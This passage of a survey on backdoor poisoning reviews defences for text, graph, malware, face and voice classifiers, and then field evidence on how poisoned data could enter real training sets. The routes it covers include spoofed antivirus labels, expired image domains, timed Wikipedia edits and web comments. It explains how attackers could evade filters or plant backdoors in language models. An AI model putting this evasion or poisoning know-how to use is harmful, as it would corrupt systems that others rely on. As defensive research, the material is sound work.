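A year after their attack on film reviews, Dai and Chen published a defence. The method in *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* looks for words that strongly affect the network and keep turning up with the same label. Each word's score has two parts: how much the LSTM's internal state changes when it reads the word, and how much the final state changes if the defender deletes the word. The five highest-scoring words become the text's keywords. The defender then ranks every pair of keyword and label by

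average score · log₁₀ n · log₁₀( (0.1·N)² / n )

where N is the size of the training set and n is the number of texts with that label in which the word is a keyword. The logarithms favour words that are keywords in many texts, up to a tenth of the data. With 25,000 reviews, their product is 11.1 for a word that is a keyword in 500 reviews and 4.3 for one that is a keyword in five. The defender deletes every text that has the top-ranked word among its keywords and retrains the model.

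On the 24 backdoored models from four data sets, the method removed at least 91% of the poisoned texts, and at least 90% of the texts it deleted were poisoned. The attack's success rate fell from more than 92% to between 0% and 15%. The highest remaining rates were for film reviews, where even a clean model misclassifies 13% of ordinary texts. When the method was run on clean data, it deleted some good texts, and accuracy fell by three points on 20Newsgroups and by one point or less on the other three data sets.

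Dai and Chen assume that the attacker plants only one backdoor, and they did not test the method against more than one. It deletes the texts connected with a single word, so a second trigger could survive unless the defender repeated the whole procedure.

Li and colleagues built the defence BFClass on their finding that a common trigger word needs more poisoned examples to work than a rare one. ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that another model has replaced, picks the most out-of-place word in each training text. The defender counts how often ELECTRA picks each word in texts with the same label, then compares that count with the minimum number of poisoned examples the word would need as a trigger. On IMDB, "director" was a suspect because its count of 393 exceeded its minimum of 282, while "the" was not because its count of 713 was below its minimum of 3,679.

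In tests with medium-frequency words on three sets of reviews, BFClass found every trigger and raised no false alarms. The attack's success rate dropped from between 91% and 95% to between 11% and 16%, about the same as for models trained without poisoned data, and accuracy on clean text did not fall. An attacker who knows the rule could stay just below the minimum. Li and colleagues estimate that the attack would then succeed less than 90% of the time, which might still be enough for a spammer.

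### The z-score filter

The filter in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, by He, Xu and colleagues, needs no trained model. It uses the same z-score that BITE's attacker uses to choose trigger words. Suppose half of a training set is positive and a trigger appears in 100 texts, all labelled positive. Then

z = (1 − 0.5) / √( 0.5 · 0.5 / 100 ) = 0.5 / 0.05 = 10

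A word unrelated to the label would almost never reach a z-score of 10 by chance. But a word like "wonderful" is related to the label, and if it appears in 1,000 texts, 80% of them positive, its z-score is 19. The filter therefore compares each word's score with the average word's, and deletes texts containing words whose scores lie about 18 standard deviations or more from that average.

A trigger that appears in 100 texts could be hard to tell from ordinary words by its z-score. In most of the experiments, however, the poisoning rate was 20%, so trigger words appeared in thousands of texts. The z-score grows with the square root of the number of texts containing the trigger, and 10,000 texts would give a score of 100.

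A trigger without fixed words creates a weaker correlation between any single word and the label. Suppose an attacker rewrites 100 texts to fit a sentence structure and labels them all positive, and 25 of them contain "when". If 100 honest texts also contain "when", half of them positive, then 75 of the 125 texts with the word are positive and its z-score is only 2.2. To catch such triggers, He and colleagues added a second filter that counts grammatical structures instead of words. They tested both filters together on BERT with SST-2, OLID, AG's News and QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences that may or may not answer them. Without a defence, every attack succeeded at least 95.9% of the time. The table gives the success rate after filtering, with the rate for a model trained on clean data in brackets.

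| Data (20% poisoned) | Rare words | Inserted sentence | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 9.0% (9.0%) | 3.4% (2.9%) | 29.7% (16.9%) |
| OLID | 32.8% (32.6%) | 37.1% (38.5%) | 59.3% (59.0%) |
| AG's News | 0.7% (0.6%) | 0.7% (0.7%) | 99.5% (4.1%) |
| QNLI | 5.6% (5.4%) | 5.2% (4.2%) | 19.1% (3.9%) |

The filter almost completely removes the backdoor when the trigger consists of fixed words. On OLID, a clean model classifies nearly as many of the rewritten texts as inoffensive, probably because the paraphrasing has removed the insults, so the 59.3% there does not mean the filter failed. It did fail against the sentence-structure attack on AG's News, where filtering made no difference.

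That filter caught 92.8% of the poisoned articles, but the roughly 1,560 it missed were enough to plant the backdoor. Another defence, DAN, compares texts with a set of trusted clean ones. It missed 1.1%, or about 240 articles, and the attack then succeeded only 5.8% of the time. The number of poisoned examples that remain therefore matters more than the percentage a filter catches. The model trained on them also matters. On QNLI, about 100 poisoned texts got through, and with the same filtered training data, the attack succeeded on 19.1% of triggered texts for BERT and 60.3% for RoBERTa.

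The filter also deletes many good texts, up to 38% of them on AG's News, but it lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points on clean data. The experimenters did not test an attacker who knows about the filter, or triggers based on writing style.

This kind of defence has to count the right unit. When the experimenters counted pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words, the rare-word attack on SST-2 still succeeded 100% of the time, because a trigger inserted at random has different neighbours in every text. The single word is an obvious unit to start with in text, but a malware trigger can be any combination of feature values, and 2,351 features contain about 2 × 10²² sets of eight. Each value may be common in benign files on its own, so a defender who checks one feature at a time could miss the trigger. Subgraphs pose a similar problem.

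### Poisoned examples that look unusual to a model

Other defences don't need to know what a trigger looks like. They train a model on the suspect data and examine the internal vector h(x) that it computes for each example. If the model recognises a poisoned example by its trigger, that vector may differ from those of ordinary examples in the class. Spectral signatures, a method developed on images, finds the direction v in which the vectors of a class vary most and gives each example the score

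( v · (h(x) − average h) )²

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores. In activation clustering, the defender instead divides the vectors of each class into groups and looks for a group of poisoned examples.

He and colleagues tried both on text. Their version of spectral signatures missed between 51% and 81% of the poisoned texts, and the attacks still succeeded at least 94.7% of the time. A likely reason is that the poisoned texts were too common to stand out as outliers. If a fifth of AG's News is poisoned, about 44% of the articles labelled "sports" are poisoned ones.

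Clustering substantially lowered the success rate in only three of twelve tests, and it worked only at high poisoning rates. On QNLI with the sentence-structure trigger, it missed 2.6% of the poisoned texts at a poisoning rate of 20%, but all of them at 5%. Without a defence, the attack still succeeded 96% of the time at the lower rate, so an attacker can evade clustering by poisoning less of the data. The word filter still worked on this data set at a poisoning rate of 1%, where it missed 0.4% of the poisoned texts and reduced the attack's success rate from 87.1% to 4.4%.

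For malware, a defence's success depends mostly on how the attacker chooses the trigger's values. In tests on Windows programs, Severi and colleagues found it hard to filter out triggers that blend into benign files. The filter that Utomo and colleagues tried had the same weakness. An attacker who expects such a filter can switch from rare values to ones that occur together in benign files, and the backdoor will still work, though less often.

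The assumption was also unreliable for faces. Wenger and colleagues found that existing defences against digitally added triggers were ineffective when the triggers were real objects that people wore. For graphs, *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* uses explanations of the model's predictions to look for triggers. The only test on voices is the verification test in *STEP*.

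### Triggers small enough to lose

A defender can try to leave out a trigger that occupies a small part of the input. Zhang, Jia and colleagues tested this on their own graph attack. The defender takes many random parts of a graph, classifies each one and uses the majority vote. A small trigger will be missing or incomplete in most of the parts.

On the Twitter data, the vote lowered the attack's success rate by 39 percentage points when the trigger had 20% as many nodes as an average graph. If the rate without the vote was the 82% measured for that trigger size, the attack still succeeded on about 43% of fake accounts, compared with 28% for fake accounts without a trigger. When the trigger had 30% as many nodes as an average graph, the vote lowered the success rate by less than 1 percentage point.

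The number of edges helps explain such a sharp change. At a density of 0.8, a trigger with 13 accounts has about 62 edges and one with 19 accounts has about 137. If each copy keeps a random tenth of the edges, it retains about six edges of the smaller trigger and 14 of the larger. A majority vote can also change suddenly, because it fails once the trigger succeeds on more than half of the copies.

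An attacker who knows about the vote can use a larger trigger, though this would be harder to build with fake accounts. In text, voting should work better against one odd word in a long review than against a sentence structure or a biblical style, which affects the whole text. It might also work against malware triggers, which can use as few as eight features, but a detector that ignores random features might also miss signs of real malware.

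### Checking labels with a second classifier

A false label can reveal a poisoned example whatever the trigger looks like. *WeDef* (Jin, Wang and Shang, 2022) trains a second classifier without the suspect labels. This classifier starts from the class names, such as "sports", or a few words typical of each class, and learns the rest from the unlabelled texts. Triggers are unrelated to those words, so the classifier should contain no backdoor.

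Suppose a defender has 1,000 texts, 50 of them poisoned with false labels, and checks the labels against those of a classifier that is right 80% of the time. The classifier agrees with the labels of about 760 of the 950 clean texts and, by mistake, with the false labels of about ten poisoned texts. If the defender keeps only the texts on which the labels agree, about 770 remain, and the poisoned share falls from 5% to about 1.3%.

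This step discards many difficult texts, which a classifier needs to become accurate. WeDef therefore trains a better classifier on the trusted texts and uses it to recover some of the others. It then trains another model to distinguish trusted texts from suspicious ones, and this model learns to recognise the trigger.

Jin and colleagues compared WeDef with BFClass and with ONION, which deletes words that make a text less predictable to a language model. The table shows attack success rates for the version of WeDef that starts from class names.

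| Trigger and data | No defence | ONION | BFClass | WeDef | Trained without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, IMDB | 100% | 25.2% | 16.2% | 20.3% | 16.7% |
| Words, AG's News | 99.3% | 5.0% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| Sentences, IMDB | 100% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 19.7% | 14.1% |
| Sentences, AG's News | 100% | 97.9% | 99.8% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Sentence structure, IMDB | 99.7% | 94.0% | 99.7% | 15.1% | 16.4% |
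| Sentence structure, AG's News | 99.8% | 94.7% | 99.6% | 9.8% | 3.2% |

ONION and BFClass work well against word triggers but are nearly useless against the other two kinds, even though all three attacks use text. WeDef works against all three and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, but its success depends on the second classifier. When that classifier started from only two typical words per class, the sentence attack on AG's News still succeeded 88.7% of the time.

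One of these results seems to contradict the z-score experiment. After WeDef had cleaned AG's News, 4% of the remaining articles, almost 4,000, still had the sentence-structure trigger and a false label. That was more than twice as many as the z-score filter had left, yet the attack mostly failed, probably because WeDef tends to keep poisoned articles whose text fits the false label. If a rewritten article sounds like technology news, a model can label it "technology" without using the trigger, so it learns little about the trigger from that article. The two experiments also used different target classes, which may explain some of the difference.

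WeDef can't stop an attack that uses correct labels, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, because there are no wrong labels for the second classifier to detect. It is therefore of little use against clean-label attacks on malware detectors.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender can also search a trained model for a change to the input that makes the model assign examples from every other class to the same class. In image classifiers, the search can start from random noise and gradually adjust it. Raj, Pal and Arora adapted this search to find accessories that act as triggers in face recognition. The true trigger was among their method's five best guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for trying the accessories one by one. Even a wrong guess would alert the owner if that accessory also activated the backdoor. However, the method looks for physical accessories, so it may not help against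 other triggers. *From Detection to Correction* instead uses models that process both images and text to look for triggers in photographs of faces.

Words can't be changed gradually, so *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, to propose triggers. The defender first trains a classifier on the suspect data and ranks the examples by how much the classifier's confidence in them changes early in training. The defender assumes that the most common label among the top 5% is the target class. The language model then reads texts from that class, suggests a pattern and inserts it into texts from other classes. It revises the pattern according to how strongly the classifier responds. In one example, it picked out "cf" in a film review and soon found that inserting it changed the classifier's answer. Finally, the defender retrains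 the classifier on texts that contain the suspected trigger but keep their original labels.

Across four attacks on three data sets, the average attack success rate fell from 93.3% to 14.3%, a drop of 79 points, although the abstract gives 76.2. Average clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.6%. The worst case was the sentence-structure attack on SST-2, where clean accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.3%, a loss few builders would accept. In the hate speech tests, three of the four clean accuracies are exactly 89.54%, which is unlikely for separately trained models and makes those figures less trustworthy.

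BadLLM-TG's lead over the next-best method, MuScleLoRA, comes almost entirely from two attacks on AG's News that MuScleLoRA failed to stop. In the other ten tests, the average attack success rate was 15.2% with BadLLM-TG and 15.7% with MuScleLoRA. The experiments used poisoning rates of 10% to 40%, so the language model saw the trigger in a large share of the target class's texts. They did not cover attacks that need only a few dozen poisoned examples, where the model would see far fewer texts containing the trigger.

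### Repairing a malware detector

A company that buys a trained malware detector can't filter the training data. In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) try to remove the backdoor from the finished model, using a small set of files the defender knows are clean.

Nguyen and colleagues first compared a clean network with a backdoored one. The trigger hardly changed neuron activity in the clean network, but in the backdoored one it shifted the activity of certain neurons, and the shift grew from layer to layer until it changed the network's output. PBP looks for those neurons by training a second model, which starts from noise, on the clean files. It then retrains the purchased model on the same files while reversing the direction of the updates for the suspect neurons.

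PBP was tested on Windows programs from EMBER and Android apps from AndroZoo, against the attack of Severi and colleagues and Jigsaw Puzzle. Nguyen and colleagues report that PBP needed clean data equal to only 1% of the training set to cut the attacks' success rate from 100% to almost 0%. The result for Jigsaw Puzzle is notable because that attack had evaded a detector trained to recognise backdoored models. But PBP changes neurons, so it can't repair decision trees such as LightGBM's. It also requires someone to check that the data are clean, and 1% of a training set as large as EMBER's is 6,000 files.

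*Fine-tuning is Not Fine* proposes a repair for graph networks, also with limited clean data.

### Training on the uncertain half

A trigger is easy to learn, so a model soon becomes confident about the examples that contain it. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, use this to choose a safe part of the training data, called a coreset. They measure the model's uncertainty about an example by its entropy:

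H = −Σ p(c) · ln p(c)

where the sum runs over the classes c. With two classes, H is 0.06 if the model gives one of them a probability of 99%, and 0.61 if it gives one 70%. A single measurement is unreliable, since by the end of training the model is confident about most clean examples too. The defender therefore adds up the entropy over 40 passes through the data, after rescaling it in each pass. Between measurements, an extra training step keeps the model unsure about difficult examples. The defender then trains a new model on the examples with the highest totals.

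This method keeps the images that a strong classifier finds hard, unlike WeDef's first step, which keeps the texts that a weak classifier finds easy. On CIFAR-10, the coreset contained about 55% of the images. The average success rate of eight attacks, each of which had succeeded at least 95% of the time, fell to 1.8%, and the most successful reached 5.7%. Average clean accuracy stayed at 94.4%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes, clean accuracy usually fell by less than one point, but it fell by 3.3 points for one attack.

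One of the eight attacks was the label-consistent attack from 2019, which keeps the true labels. The coreset contained none of its altered images, although they might be expected to look difficult and be selected, and the attack's success rate was 0.9%. This result is encouraging for malware and other settings where attackers can't choose labels, but a file altered to look malicious may keep a model uncertain for longer than an altered image does.

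Zhao and Wressnegger's main results are for photographs of objects and road signs. They also tested the defence on a text classification task and against four attacks designed with knowledge of it, which few other studies in this field do. They did not test it on graphs, malware or biometric systems.

### Coverage by type of data

The table groups the defences by the assumption they rely on. Percentages for text are attack success rates after the defence is applied, and a dash marks a combination that none of these studies tested. The table excludes control over who supplies the data, which is a different kind of protection.

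| Data | Trigger favours one label | Poisoned or triggered inputs look unusual | Trigger is small | Second classifier, reconstruction or repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Strong against fixed words; 99.5% for sentence structure on AG's News | Spectral signatures failed; clustering helped in 3 of 12 tests | – | WeDef from class names: 5–20%; BadLLM-TG: 1–29% |
| Graphs | – | Detection from explanations | Vote weakened a 20% trigger but not a 30% one | Repair with limited clean data |
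| Malware | – | Caught rare values; mostly missed values that occur together in benign files | – | PBP: almost 0% reported, neural networks only |
| Faces | – | Existing defences failed against real objects; newer detection with vision-language models | – | True accessory among five guesses 74% of the time |
| Speaker verification | – | One test, against the 20-tone attack | – | – |

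## Field evidence: how poisoned samples could enter real training sets

In nearly all the experiments so far, the researchers put the poisoned examples into the training set themselves. A real attacker has to get them in through the builder's usual data sources, and in many attacks the examples also need a particular label. How hard this is depends on who supplies the data and who labels it.

### Threat feeds and pooled antivirus labels

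A company that trains a malware detector needs a huge variety of harmless programs as well as malware. Severi and colleagues explain that this variety is hard to cover because it includes software written for a single customer, many versions of popular products and the output of different compilers. Companies therefore rely on threat feeds, which are streams of files that the public submits to a platform for checking. One such platform, VirusTotal, runs each file through more than 70 antivirus engines. Builders of training sets usually label a file as malware if enough engines flag it, and as benign if none or almost none do. A company may add a small set of files that its own staff have vetted, but the feed is too large to check by hand.

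An attacker can submit files like anyone else, but Severi and colleagues thought the labels were safe because they come from several independent engines, which "would be impossible for an attacker to control". They therefore used a clean-label attack.

Lan and colleagues showed in 2025 that the belief was wrong in one direction, because an attacker can get harmless apps flagged as malware. Engines recognise many known threats by their signatures, such as a digital fingerprint of a particular file. The researchers added a tiny file with a known signature to harmless Android apps, in a place where it did nothing. They submitted 160 of these apps to VirusTotal, and at least one engine flagged each app. On average, 13 of the 62 available engines raised an alarm (the figure in the paper's introduction is 20). As a control, they submitted 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and repacked without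 adding anything, and no engine flagged any of them.

They ran a larger test offline, to avoid filling a public service with false malware. Of 14 antivirus products for phones, nine worked without an internet connection, and each of the 19,067 apps that could be installed was flagged by at least one of those nine. The paper gives the average detection rate as 2%, which can't be right, since an app flagged by just one of nine products has a detection rate of 11%. The 2 may be the average number of products that flagged each app.

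In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported tests on Windows programs of flipping antivirus labels from malware to benign and from benign to malware. An antivirus engine may base its verdict on a few bytes that match a signature, whereas a learned detector combines evidence from the whole file. A very small change can therefore reverse the engine's label while barely changing the features the detector learns from. The detector then trains on a file whose features resemble malware but whose label is "benign", or the reverse. RAMP also exploited this disagreement between engine and detector, but it changed how the detector rated a file while the engines' label stayed the same.

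| Test by Yang and colleagues | Benign files altered to look malicious | Malware altered to look benign |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of VirusTotal engines that flagged a file (30 files of each kind) | 0 → 25.9 | 52.4 → 29.4 |
| Average share of labels reversed, 13 engines tested one at a time | 86%, for ten engines; the method found nothing that worked on the other three | 91% |

According to Yang and colleagues, dataset builders commonly label a file as malware if about ten or more engines flag it. The altered benign files are well past that threshold, but so is the altered malware, which almost any builder would still label as malware. The researchers suggest that further changes could fool the remaining engines, because fooling each one took so few altered bytes. They did not test this on VirusTotal, which limits queries, but on their own computers they got a "benign" verdict from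 all 13 engines at once for 30 malware files.

They also did not require the altered malware to run, because a training program only reads it. Any samples that no longer work are arguably harmless, so the engines' new verdicts on them are less wrong than they look.

Both studies simulated targeted poisoning without a backdoor trigger. A few mislabelled near-copies of a program were often enough to make a detector misclassify the original. To hide malware behind a trigger using false labels, an attacker would need the engines to label malware containing the trigger as benign. Nobody has shown this on a live service that pools many engines, although a builder who relies on a single engine is more exposed. It is easier to get harmless files labelled as malicious, which would suit a different backdoor. If those files shared a trigger, a detector could learn to flag any program that contained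 it, and an attacker could use this to discredit other people's software.

The attacker can therefore get files labeled "malicious" on a live service, but getting them labeled "benign" has only been shown with engines in a laboratory. Clean-label attacks do not require the attacker to obtain either label, though all these attacks need someone to collect the files, which both studies assumed would happen. People building real training sets may drop duplicates, scan files again some weeks later or check who submitted them. VirusTotal also deleted the 160 spoofed apps at Lan and colleagues' request.

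### Web images and Wikipedia

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could alter training data, an ability that hundreds of earlier papers on poisoning had assumed. It first considers collections of captioned images, which are often too large or legally too risky to distribute as files. The maintainer instead publishes a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and users download the images themselves. By then some of the web domains have expired, and anyone can buy one and put different images at the old addresses.

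At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by spending $60 a year on expired domains. To find out whether people still downloaded such data sets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten data sets and logged the requests. They served no images, but counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The attacker in this scheme can't edit the captions, but can make a caption false by replacing its picture with one of something else. Fixed captions therefore give much weaker protection than Severi and colleagues expected from antivirus labels. In a local test, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images with suitable captions in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the collection. They then trained a model to match pictures with text, and it gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of cases. This was again targeted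 poisoning, with no trigger.

Their second route was Wikipedia, which supplied more than 75% of the words in BERT's training data. Developers normally use the snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month instead of the live site. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit that is on the page when the snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot, and the schedule is predictable enough for an attacker to time edits to it. From 18 months of past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get changes into 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from about 1% to 25%. They made no edits, and they expect that limits on editing and blocked accounts would keep a real attacker below these figures.

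Wikipedia articles have no class labels, so poisoning them can affect the pretraining of a language model but reaches a text classifier only indirectly. The classifier's labelled examples come from elsewhere. On a review site, the reviewer's star rating can serve as the label, so someone posting a fake review would control both the text and its class. A developer might also accept a prepared data set because it improves a benchmark score, as Wu and colleagues imagined. Neither route has a measurement comparable to the one for Wikipedia.

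### Comments on ordinary web pages

Most pretraining text comes from ordinary web pages, and an attacker who doesn't own a page may still be able to comment on it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how many such comments would end up in a training set. The researchers looked at 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of those pages, they replaced the real comments with their own text. The conversion of the pages to plain text preserved 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters of an open data set called Dolma 3. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

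0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%. To get 250 documents into the training set, the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those have no comments at all. If he skipped them, about 6,300 successful comments would do.

These numbers are probably too favourable to the attacker. The researchers posted nothing on real sites, where a login or a moderator might have stopped them. Their comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas the documents of Souly and colleagues averaged about 1,700 tokens, so 250 comments may not have the same effect as 250 of those documents. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In a separate test, such rewriting removed poison designed to make a model produce nonsense, but kept about two-thirds of the false claims about companies and products.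 The estimate also depends on the filters used, and it covers only one set of them.

Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they turned out not to be a workable way to insert poisoned samples. The programs that collect plain text from the web don't pick up the content of advertisements.

### Graphs, faces and voices

People who send Bitcoin or open social-media accounts add nodes and edges to graphs that others may build, but they don't normally choose the labels. The graph experiments edited stored graphs, so they didn't test this route. The closest thing to field evidence concerns software. Yang and colleagues attacked eight detectors, one of which represents each program as a graph, and their poisoning worked about as well on that one as on the others. A graph classifier that gets its files and labels from threat feeds is exposed to the weaknesses of those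 feeds.

For faces, Carlini and colleagues examined three older collections of celebrity photographs, each published as a list of web addresses with names:

| Collection | Images | Share on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 million | 3.70% | At least 0.17%, about 4,400 | At least 3 |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | At least 0.61%, about 600 | At least 7 |
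| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32%, about 190 | At least 15 |

Chen and colleagues needed only 57 photographs for one of their triggers, but all 57 were labeled with the target's name. The images on expired domains presumably show many different celebrities, and Carlini and colleagues did not count how many images under any one name an attacker could control.

A company that builds its own recogniser gets its photographs from staff, customers or outside suppliers, and the study of public collections provides little evidence about these sources. Carlini and colleagues did not examine voice recordings. VoxCeleb's clips come from people who uploaded them to YouTube, but that alone doesn't show that any of them could plant a backdoor. After deployment, users supply new samples of their own faces, and Lovisotto and colleagues used this route to poison stored templates.

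### Demonstrations and confirmed cases

To backdoor a deployed classifier, an attacker must plant poisoned examples, and those examples must receive the label the attack needs. A developer must then collect them and train on them, and the trigger must work in the finished product. Researchers have tested some of these steps on live services and simulated the rest.

| Study | Tested live | Simulated or estimated |
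|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | False "malicious" labels on 160 Android apps | Training on the false labels |
| Yang and colleagues | Changed verdicts on 60 Windows programs | "Benign" labels from 13 engines together; training |
| Carlini and colleagues | Control of expired domains; downloads by real users | Replaced images; training; Wikipedia edits |
| *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* | Nothing | Comments, filters and training |

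These are all demonstrations, and none documents a backdoor that an attacker planted in a deployed classifier. Nobody could responsibly demonstrate the whole attack on a real product, because its users would be left with a poisoned model. If a security company announced that it had caught such an attack, outsiders would need to examine the poisoned data or the model to confirm it. They would have to show that the trigger changes the model's answers and that someone planted it deliberately. The second is hard to show, since Khaddaj and colleagues argue that an accidental pattern can look exactly like a planted one.

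Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale data set, and they searched for signs of one. If an attacker had bought expired domains, some domains should have changed both owners and images after the data set's list of image links was published. In CC3M, a collection of 3.3 million captioned images, they checked every domain with more than ten images. One domain met both conditions, and it belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, more than four million domains had at least one changed image. The researchers checked a few thousand of these, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

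This is some evidence that nobody had used expired domains to poison those two collections on a large scale by 2022. It is weak evidence about small attacks, because a backdoor may need only a few hundred images. It also can't show whether someone has poisoned a threat feed with correctly labelled files.

Attacks are probably rare. A malware author who only wants to get one program past a detector can modify that program directly, and Severi and colleagues say this takes less computation at the outset. Poisoning means waiting for the next round of training without knowing whether the detector's builder collected the poisoned files. A backdoor is worth the effort mainly for someone who expects to use it many times.

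But a successful attack would also be hard to detect. The owner of a poisoned malware detector would see only a few missed files, and even a clean detector misses some. Many training sets are private, so outsiders can't search them for triggers. If each attack had a 50% chance of being discovered, five attacks would almost certainly produce at least one known case. At 10%, 28 attacks would all stay hidden about one time in 20, and at 1%, so would almost 300. The chance of discovery is unknown, so we can't tell from the lack of known cases whether attacks are rare.

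### Control of data sources

Controlling where the data come from could protect any of these classifiers because, unlike filtering for triggers, it doesn't depend on the trigger's form.

To stop an attacker from swapping images, Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a cryptographic hash with each image's address. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and in practice it changes if the file does. Six of the data sets adopted hashes, and the researchers added a hash check to the most popular download program. Three data sets released after their paper first appeared had no hashes. Hashes also help only if someone checks them. FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes, but of the six most popular download programs for each data set, only one checked them.

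Accepting only exact copies of the original images would exclude more than 60% of the CC3M images that were still online in 2023. Of the dataset's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still available, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. The rest had changed, often just because a website had resized or compressed its pictures.

If Wikipedia editors had a day to correct an article before it went into the snapshot, they would catch about 90% of the vandalism, compared with 50% after five minutes. Developers who use other web pages could remove comments or filter them separately from the main text. Websites could require a login to comment, and WordPress alone runs about 85% of the pages with comments in the 2026 sample.

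Yang and colleagues recommend that builders of malware detectors record who submitted each file, limit the number of near-identical files and inspect those whose labels change abruptly. They did not test these measures, but they did test six existing defences against poisoning, and the attack still succeeded on more than 80% of its targets after each one. A limit on near-identical files would probably work well against their attack, which used between 5 and 100 versions of each target program. It would do less against a backdoor, because the poisoned files only need to share the trigger and can otherwise be different programs.

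A builder could also train only on files from trusted sources, but would then lose much of the variety that makes threat feeds useful. This wouldn't protect against the people who run those sources, and the insider in Chen and colleagues' badge example would pass all of these checks.
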